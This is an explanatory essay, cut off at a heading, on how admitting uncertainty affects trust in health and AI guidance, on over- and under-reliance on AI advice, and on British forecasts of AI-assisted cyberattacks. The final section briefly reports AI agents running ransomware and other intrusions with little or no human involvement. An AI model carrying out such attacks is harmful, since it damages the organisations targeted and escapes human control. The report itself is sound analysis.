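Officials often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit they aren't sure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran the largest early test of this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

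The next table combines the four experiments and gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. An effect of −0.2 is small, because the average person in the affected group would still be more trusting than about 42% of the comparison group.

| Compared with the figure alone | With a range | With a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
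| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced people's trust in the source. It slightly reduced their trust in the number, which is reasonable when the number is uncertain. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because readers learned that there was a problem but not how big it was.

People found the figure no more uncertain when the text said "an estimated 116,000" than when it left out "estimated". Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment, with 1,531 readers. The range made the figure seem a little less certain but didn't lower trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

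People might react differently when their own health is at stake. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. The text said that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range to projected deaths didn't reduce trust, even though the range was as wide as 371 to 1,081 a day.

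Kreps and Kriner (2020) report the main contrary result in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. They ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020 and found that stressing uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could erode trust in science in some contexts. In one experiment, according to Kerr and colleagues, people trusted scientists less when a forecast of deaths was a range instead of a single number.

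American politics is a more plausible reason for the difference than a general dislike of ranges around forecasts, which the British experiment makes unlikely. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* reports that Kreps and Kriner also showed people criticism of the scientific models from each party. Criticism by Democrats reduced trust, while criticism by Republicans had little effect, perhaps because people expected it. A range around a death forecast may have reminded Americans of a political argument that was much less familiar in Britain. Kriner told PsyPost, in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust*, that the results might have been different a few months later.

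Recent reviews of the research mostly support van der Bles and Kerr. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with no clear effect in 23 of them. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and separated the reasons for uncertainty. Both effects it found were tiny: admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12.

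Telling people that a finding is uncertain can raise trust in some and lower it in others, even if average trust doesn't change. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people, in which the response depended on what readers already believed. The proposed explanation is that someone who agrees with a finding is disappointed to hear that it is uncertain, while someone who doubts it finds the admission fair. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such difference between people with positive and negative views of immigration, so it may appear only on some subjects or with some wordings.

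### When the first statement turns out to be wrong

These experiments mostly measured trust right after the announcement. For an agency in early 2020, trust after the evidence changed mattered at least as much.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then learned that, according to the best new research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

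The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had heard the confident version, ending up 0.34 standard deviations below the other. That group's willingness to get vaccinated also fell further.

The true figure of 40% was outside the range of 50% to 70%, so the cautious announcement was wrong too. It still offered some protection, which suggests that people responded to the representative's honesty about the limits of the data as much as to the range. The design can't show which words mattered, because the two announcements differed in several ways. The participants were also younger than the general public, and 71% were women.

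Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns ran a cleaner test in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, with 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020. Everyone saw the same estimate of how effective or how safe a vaccine was, and some also saw a range around it. An update then put the result at the worst end of that range. Seeing the range did not reduce people's initial willingness to have the vaccine. After disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing than those who had seen only the estimate.

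The benefit of giving a range was smaller for safety and could have been due to chance. The update raised the estimated risk of serious side effects from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and many people seem to have regarded both as very small. Ranges also did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine itself. Stedtnitz and colleagues didn't measure trust in whoever had made the estimate.

*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports an 800-person experiment that is the closest match to a reversal by a health agency. A fictitious public health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and new evidence then overturned that finding. The authority lost less trust when its original announcement had communicated uncertainty. If the WHO had written in March 2020 that it had no reports of airborne spread but that investigators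 had hardly looked for it, it would probably have lost less trust in July.

Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty raised support for policies in the short term, although later changes to the projections could cancel the gain or even reduce trust in science. A minister who needs people to stay at home this week may accept that risk, especially if they will have left office by the time the forecast fails.

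### Being open about drawbacks

Officials may also be tempted to leave out bad news. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of doing so on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Some participants read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, such as that it was "sufficiently effective". Others read a plain statement that it was worse than a flu vaccine in some respect.

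Telling people plainly about the vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to have it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that the plain message was barely more damaging to willingness than the vague one. An agency therefore gains very little by keeping quiet about a drawback, even before anyone finds out.

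Admitting that evidence is weak can make people less willing to follow advice, though. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* reports two trials in which people were told how good the evidence was for measures against COVID-19. In one, people who read that the evidence for eye protection was of low quality trusted the information less and were less likely to say they would wear eye protection. A candid message about masks in April 2020 would probably have persuaded fewer people to wear them. Officials who think a precaution is worth taking on weak evidence have to argue for it on other grounds, such as its low cost.

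### What the surveys show

Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) sets out a common explanation that the public lost trust during the pandemic because experts overstated their confidence and the evidence then shifted. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists did fall, from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, before recovering slightly to 76% a year later.

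The mask reversal did no visible damage to trust at first. Pew did the April survey more than two weeks after the CDC had changed its advice, and confidence was slightly higher than it had been in 2019. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 83% of Americans trusted the CDC that same month, but only 67% did by September. The timing makes it harder to blame the reversal for that fall, though its effect may have been delayed while people took it in or politicians turned it into a grievance.

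Party politics explains much of the later fall in confidence in scientists. Between April 2020 and October 2023, confidence fell from 85% to 61% among Republicans, but only from 91% to 86% among Democrats. Both groups had received the same changing advice on masks. *The belief that politics drive scientific research* describes how politicians and broadcasters encouraged the idea that scientists had political motives, including President Trump's claim that officials were delaying drug trials to hurt his re-election. The reversals may have given those critics a good example, in which case politics and the changed advice lowered confidence together, and no survey can separate their effects.

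Americans were also losing confidence in institutions that had never advised anyone about masks. Gallup's average confidence rating for a set of institutions that includes banks, churches and newspapers fell from 36% in 2020 to 27% in 2022. The CDC also made mistakes that had nothing to do with masks. The first COVID-19 tests it sent out were faulty, and in August 2020 it stopped recommending that everyone exposed to the virus get tested, then reversed that change within a month.

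Germany is a useful comparison because its public health institute also changed its advice on masks in early April 2020. *An anchor in troubled times* reports surveys in which 46% of Germans trusted science and research in 2019, 73% in mid-April 2020 and 60% that November. Trust can therefore rise sharply in the same month as a reversal, probably because frightened people look to experts. German trust later fell, as it did in the United States, but stayed above its 2019 level.

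The red meat study suggests that disagreement between institutions may do more harm than one institution changing its advice. According to *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years*, Finland's health institute and the ministry above it disagreed over restrictions in autumn 2021, when the institute wanted a more relaxed approach. Finns who lost confidence that year could have been reacting to this dispute rather than to a change in advice.

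*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing. People aren't always right about why they hold an opinion, and this group was already sceptical. But they complained about unclear and incomplete information, which an agency can fix without promising never to change its advice. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) makes a similar point, that authorities didn't always explain candidly why their advice had changed.

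The surveys can't show how much the reversals lowered trust, just as general polls couldn't after BSE. The experiments are better evidence that changed advice can lower trust, but they measure the effect minutes after a reminder, and nobody knows how long it lasts. Gretton and Mastroianni say they know of no research on what happens when an agency admits uncertainty repeatedly over months.

### Admitting a mistake

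The experiments on COVID-19 advice described here didn't test the effect of admitting an error, which is different from warning people that advice may change. The best evidence on such admissions concerns individual scientists. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, ran two studies with 702 people and found that readers had more trust in researchers who criticised their own earlier work and promised to do better.

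A health agency has more to lose than a psychologist whose experiment failed, because people may have died after following its advice. In August 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the agency had made "pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes" and announced a reorganisation. We can't tell from the polls whether that helped, because so much else was happening. At most, the research suggests that an open correction is unlikely to make matters worse than the mistake already has. Quietly changing the wording is risky too, because anyone who kept a copy of the old page can publish the two versions side by side.

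### From health advice to advice about technology

The findings about ranges probably carry over to official statements on AI. They hold for unemployment, migration and tigers as well as for hospital admissions, so they don't depend on fear of a disease. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) covered a disputed technology, nuclear power, as well as COVID-19 vaccines. It compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. People found the two equally trustworthy on vaccines, and trusted the balanced one more on nuclear power. Those who were neutral or negative to begin with preferred the balanced message on both subjects. The persuasive message won more support for nuclear power, so a government that mainly wants people to adopt a technology may be reluctant to stop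 using persuasive messages.

The result on hedging words may also apply to guidance such as the civil service playbook. If readers don't notice "estimated" in front of a number, they may not notice "currently" in "AI systems currently lack reasoning" either, though nobody seems to have tested that word.

It is harder to say whether forewarning would work. Gretton and colleagues studied advice that became more cautious as evidence grew, and they don't know whether people react the same way when advice becomes less cautious. A correction to a statement about AI could make people more cautious in one respect and less cautious in another. If the judiciary announced that chatbots can now produce convincing legal analysis, a judge might feel freer to use one but also worry more about the arguments litigants submit.

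People also follow guidance on chatbots much less closely than they followed news about vaccines. Most civil servants would never notice that a sentence in the playbook had changed, so the change could hardly reduce their trust in the government. They are more likely to discover that the sentence is wrong by using a tool that does what it supposedly can't. Batteux's experiment is the nearest equivalent because the contradiction there also came from outside the government. The people in it who had heard the confident version lost more trust.

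Statements about what AI can do are also much more likely to change than most health advice, often within a year. That favours a forewarning, because its drawback in the experiment appeared only when the advice stayed the same. The forewarning could be as short as "We tested these tools in October 2026 and expect newer ones to do better." The same paragraph could include a range. If an institution's own tests found that a tool answered between 70% and 85% of questions correctly, depending on the subject, the experiments give little reason to fear that publishing both figures would reduce trust in the institution.

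## What outdated statements do to people who use AI

A civil servant who reads that "AI systems currently lack reasoning" could stop giving AI tools any work that involves an argument, or keep using them and check every line. She could assume that a tool is wrong whenever it disagrees with her. Or she could ignore the sentence, because the tool she uses has done this kind of work well for months. If the sentence is out of date, every reaction except the last would waste her time or lead her to reject correct answers.

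### When checking is worth the time

Suppose an AI user has 100 answers from an AI tool. Checking one takes her 10 minutes and always reveals any mistake. Missing a mistake loses her 60 minutes more than catching it. Checking an answer therefore saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is more than one in six, because a sixth of 60 minutes is 10 minutes.

If guidance leads a user to expect mistakes in 40% of an AI's answers, she may check all 100 of them, which takes 1,000 minutes. If the true rate is 5%, she could have checked none and lost only 300 minutes to the five mistakes she missed. She has wasted 700 minutes, or nearly twelve hours, by following the guidance.

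A colleague trusts his tool too much. He expects 5% of its answers to be wrong, so he checks none of them, but 40% are wrong. He loses 2,400 minutes to the 40 mistakes he misses. Checking everything would have taken 1,000 minutes, so he wasted 1,400, twice as many as she did.

The table shows how much time each of them wastes at different stakes.

| Cost of a missed mistake | Check if the error rate is above | Wasted by expecting 40% when it is 5% | Wasted by expecting 5% when it is 40% |
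|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 17% | 700 minutes | 1,400 minutes |
| 3 hours | 6% | 100 minutes | 6,200 minutes |
| 10 hours | 2% | 0 | 0 |

If a missed mistake wastes less than 25 minutes, neither of them should check, whichever error rate they expect. If it wastes more than 200 minutes, both should check everything. The error rate they expect changes what they do only when the time lost is between those two amounts. Guidance that exaggerates the error rate therefore does no harm to someone who loses ten hours to each missed mistake, because she should have been checking anyway.

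Either of them could avoid most of the waste by checking 20 answers first. At a 5% error rate, 20 answers should contain about one mistake, and at 40% about eight. If those are the only two possible rates, and she calls the tool bad when she finds four or more mistakes, she will be wrong less than 2% of the time. With the good tool, the whole job would take her about 450 minutes instead of 1,000.

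*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes a more refined version, in which the checker groups answers by the AI's stated confidence and samples from each group. Stated confidence is too unreliable to replace the sample. On one of the benchmarks, all eight models were overconfident on average, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model.

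Refusing to use the tool can waste more time than checking too much. Suppose it takes her 30 minutes to write an answer from scratch, so 100 answers take 3,000 minutes. With the good tool, she could check every answer and rewrite the five bad ones in 1,150 minutes. Even with the bad tool, checking every answer and rewriting the 40 bad ones would take 2,200 minutes.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and found that people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. People who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use it. Wrong beliefs about what AI can do may explain some of that difference, but so could employers' rules or a lack of access.

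### Rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice

Professionals often have their own answer before they see the AI's and must then decide whether to change it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

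Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

The two rates are similar, but the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so its advice could have helped the physicians 171 times and hurt them only 48 times. They failed to adopt 61 of the AI's correct answers and gave up 17 correct answers of their own. On these questions, under-reliance lost them more than three times as many correct answers as over-reliance. A warning that made them more suspicious of the AI in general would probably have lowered their scores.

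Physicians adopted the AI's answer much more often when they thought a citation supported it. When the AI was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation, and in 2 of 25 without one. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so something else about the answers may have contributed. Still, the physicians seem to have judged each answer partly on its apparent evidence, and a sentence about AI in general wouldn't help them spot a citation that only looks supportive.

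The study used exam questions rather than patients, and its AI system ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was far from the best model available in 2026. A better model would have given correct advice more often, so rejecting its advice would have been a mistake even more often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI that was right 75% of the time. People overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they scored at most about 64%, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with it. Richer displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more often but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

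An official statement could have the opposite effect, making people agree less often with an AI tool's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the tool is right 75% of the time and people's chance of rejecting an answer rises by the same amount for right and wrong answers, they will reject three additional right answers for each additional wrong one.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 and found that over-reliance was a bigger problem than distrust of correct output, at 23.9% compared with 4.6%. The study counted physicians as trusting an output only if they gave it the top rank for reliance. Physicians don't have one fixed attitude to AI that guidance could correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's tendency to follow automated advice too readily seems to vary with the task,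 the interface and who is accountable.

Older trials had already shown that pairing people with a good AI system doesn't guarantee good results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians using it showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

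### Knowing which answers are wrong

Even with an accurate statement of a tool's error rate, users know only how many answers to expect to be wrong, not which ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could pick out the wrong answers. The experiments involved 301 Americans and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini). Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

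One way to score those estimates is to measure how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

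On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and someone used to models doing better would have expected a higher score.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied what the models told people. People trusted answers that began with "I am not sure" less than answers that began with "I am sure", and they trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them spot mistakes. Their estimates were closer to the truth in cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. So people do respond to warnings about particular answers, and these warnings help if they come with the answers most likely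 to be wrong. "AI cannot reason" can't help in this way because it applies equally to every answer.

Better models haven't removed the problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave their answers an average confidence of 88% but got 79% right. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model whose confidence is accurate on average could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Similarly, a user who checks only the answers the AI seems unsure about would have to check many correct answers to catch most of the errors.

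### Whether experience corrects a wrong belief

An outdated statement may not matter much if people learn what AI can do by using it, and many now have the chance. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

But using a tool teaches people about its accuracy only if they find out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two nearly identical experiments in which people discussed questions with AI assistants that differed in how helpful they were. In the first, people got feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the different assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. In the second, psychology students got no feedback, and their reliance didn't change systematically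 over the conversations, even though their stated opinions of the assistants showed some awareness of the difference in helpfulness.

An official statement about what AI can do is likely to have the most influence, for good or ill, on work where nobody sees the mistakes. A programmer finds out within seconds that code won't run, but a civil servant who asks for a summary of a 200-page consultation may never learn what it left out. Even programmers don't get feedback on everything. Those in METR's 2025 trial could see whether their code worked, but they still thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

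General familiarity with AI also doesn't seem to help people much to decide when to rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the under-reliance rate on a question-answering task was 43.5% among people who used AI at least once a week and 41.4% among those who used it about once a month. Over-reliance rates were also similar, at 29.9% and 28.9%.

Higher stakes don't fully correct people's judgement either. The worked example assumes that someone who could lose three hours to a mistake will be more careful than someone who could lose twenty minutes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong, yet people with access to it almost stopped saying "I don't know". Without a reward for accuracy, they answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without AI. When they could earn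 money for accuracy, they asked the AI less and did better, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. The rewards were small, so a surgeon or a judge might respond more strongly to the stakes they face.

A warning would have helped these people, but only one about the specific tool they were using. Many of them probably already knew that chatbots make mistakes.

### What people believe AI can do

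The best recent survey on this question comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, surveyed in August. Both groups said when they thought AI could do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

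The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed much more about the future.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Among people who use AI at work, a task now takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

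The figures for adults' own work come from those with jobs. Between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out, so the agreement is among people who had an opinion. The employees couldn't choose "don't know", but they could skip questions. The adults came from an online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet.

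The public didn't rate today's AI much lower than Anthropic's staff did, which suggests that official denials haven't strongly shaped public opinion. But American adults have little reason to read guidance for British civil servants or judges, so the survey can't show how that guidance affects the people it is for. Agreement between the groups also doesn't prove that either is right.

News reports can be imprecise about survey results, just as they can about test results. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey of about 9,700 people who use Anthropic's chatbot. About 33% said AI could do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said all of their work. So about half of users think AI could do at least 30% of their work. The share who think it could do half or more must be lower, unless everyone in the 30% to 60% group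 thought AI could do at least half of their tasks.

The public's lower expectations for 2030 may prove right, but its recent forecasts were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Public opinion can also change quickly. When the survey firm put Anthropic's questions to 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month.

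### Evidence on official statements themselves

None of the experiments described here gave people official guidance and then observed them using an AI tool. The claim that an outdated sentence in a playbook causes people to rely on AI too little is therefore an inference from studies of other kinds of information.

Some experiments have tested something fairly similar. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies in which researchers gave people a general disclaimer, described the AI's typical failures or its accuracy in a particular setting, or trained them to use it. These treatments are usually about the tool people are about to use, and people see them just before or during the task. A civil servant may have read the playbook months ago, and it describes "AI systems", not the product her department bought. Both differences probably weaken the playbook's effect.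 The government's authority could strengthen it, especially if a manager turns the sentence into a rule about what staff may use AI for.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that helping users form accurate expectations of a system could make them less likely to over-rely on it. The research behind this suggestion comes wholly or largely from AI companies. If accurate expectations help, inaccurate ones presumably do some harm, but the suggestion concerns a particular system, not AI in general.

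A government could cheaply test how its wording affects people who use AI. It could give one group of civil servants the sentence "AI systems currently lack reasoning", a second group a test result, with its date, for the AI tool on their computers, and a third group no guidance. All three groups would do the same work with that tool, and researchers would record how often people used it, how many answers they checked, and how much correct and incorrect advice they rejected. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether either text made a difference.

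### Whether underestimating AI is the safer mistake

Many officials would say they would rather be too cautious about AI than not cautious enough. The worked example partly supports them. When each missed mistake wasted an hour, expecting too many errors wasted 700 minutes in total, and expecting too few wasted 1,400. When each wasted three hours, the difference was much larger.

The result reverses when the stakes are lower. If each missed mistake wastes 30 minutes, the cautious user wastes 850 minutes and the trusting one 200. They waste the same amount of time when each missed mistake wastes about 44 minutes. In much office work, such as drafting routine emails or tidying notes, a missed mistake probably wastes less than that.

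The best advice also depends on how likely the tool is to be bad. Suppose the stakes are the original one hour, and an official knows only that a tool's error rate is either 5% or 40%. Telling staff to expect 40% is the better bet if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the tool is that bad. As tools improve, that chance falls, so advice that was sensibly cautious for one generation of tools can become wasteful for the next.

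The argument for caution also depends on a suspicious user checking the tool's answers. If she gives up on the tool instead, she spends 3,000 minutes writing answers that she could have produced in 450 with the good tool, even without checking them. She loses 2,550 minutes, more than the trusting colleague lost by believing a bad tool.

Suspicion of AI can make people less accurate as well as slower. The physicians in the dermatology study would have stayed at 70.8% accuracy if they had rejected all of the AI's advice. Accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy to about 87.5%, higher than they achieved by choosing which advice to follow.

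## Preparing for stronger systems and keeping guidance current

A hospital deciding how much to spend on computer security has to rely on official forecasts of what AI will let attackers do, because it can't test next year's attacks in advance. An office worker, by contrast, can check 20 of an AI tool's answers and get a fair idea of how good it is.

### Two forecasts of AI-assisted cyber attacks

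In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes these forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025.

Both assessments use the probability terms shared by British intelligence analysts. "Unlikely" means a chance of 25% to 35%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The table compares some of the forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

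| Published | Forecast | Chance on the scale | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | 95% or more | Probably right, but hard to measure |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI are "unlikely" before 2025 | 25–35% | No well-documented case by then |
| May 2025 | AI tools will "highly likely" give more groups the means to break into systems | 80–90% | Right |
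| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | 25–35% | Automated attacks have happened, but perhaps not "advanced" ones |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" | None given | Wrong for at least some attacks |

The 2024 assessment suggested that a rise in the number, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 the following year. The count then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*, although attackers had better AI tools than ever. These totals include attacks that didn't involve AI, so they can't show whether the forecast was right.

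Events soon cast doubt on the NCSC's forecast about automation. Six months after the NCSC made it, Anthropic reported an attack in which AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, though the company still thought a fully autonomous attack was unrealistic (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported that an AI agent had run an entire ransomware attack, meant to extort money from the victim. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) described it as the first of its kind. In November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack with no human involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Sysdig and Google may define full automation differently, and both have some reason to announce a first because they sell security services.

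The NCSC can still defend its forecast because the assessment doesn't define "advanced". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said on 24 November that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. On that view, the attacks were automated but not advanced. "To 2027" is also unclear, since it could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

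Even a clear case of an advanced automated attack wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because about three in ten of the events the NCSC calls "unlikely" should happen if it uses the word correctly. Testing its judgement would require a few dozen forecasts with clear outcomes. The sentence about skilled attackers is different because it has no probability word. It may have been meant only for advanced attacks, but as a general claim it was false by July 2026, if Sysdig's account is correct.

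The NCSC did warn in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely". This warning was good advice and works much like the forewarning in the experiments on health advice, but readers couldn't tell from it which forecasts to doubt.

In May 2024, between the NCSC's two assessments, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. This was consistent with test results at the time. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, before April 2025 no AI could solve the expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and weakly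 defended, but the 2024 finding was clearly outdated within two years.

### Whether the forecasts hurt anyone's preparation

There is no evidence that an organisation was hacked because it read "unlikely" and relaxed its security. The NCSC's main advice, such as installing security updates and protecting passwords, was the same whatever the probability. According to Martin, the agency said in November 2026 that good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that followed the advice in 2024 was therefore well protected against the automated attacks of 2026.

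Defences that take years to build are a harder case. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. The government first described the plan in July 2026, the same month as Sysdig's report. Nobody has shown that a higher forecast in 2025 would have led it to allocate the money sooner. But a planner who treats "unlikely" as "won't happen" will start too late about three times in ten, and the government's lack of a plan for being wrong about BSE shows how damaging a late start can be.

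### How quickly the evidence now changes

AISI measures how long a cyber task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did much better than either trend would predict, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

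That difference matters a lot to an agency like the NCSC, which published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, about 18 months after its May 2025 assessment. Over 18 months, the tasks AI can complete get about five times longer if the doubling time is eight months, and about 14 times longer if it is 4.7 months. An official who had planned on the November estimate would have had to revise the plan three months later.

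AISI's tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, and without a cap on computing, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time. METR has a similar problem with tests of the skills needed for AI research. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these skills as "getting harder to measure". An agency that waits for a precise measurement before changing its guidance may never get one.

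Some of the NCSC's statements in autumn 2026 stayed current for only weeks. Martin reports that when the agency launched its annual review on 3 November, experts hadn't yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses to match the surge in weaknesses found. Three weeks later the agency announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be right, since they measure different things and reports of attacks take time to arrive. But a company board that read only the review would have missed the more urgent news. In December the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

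### What Anthropic reported about its own research

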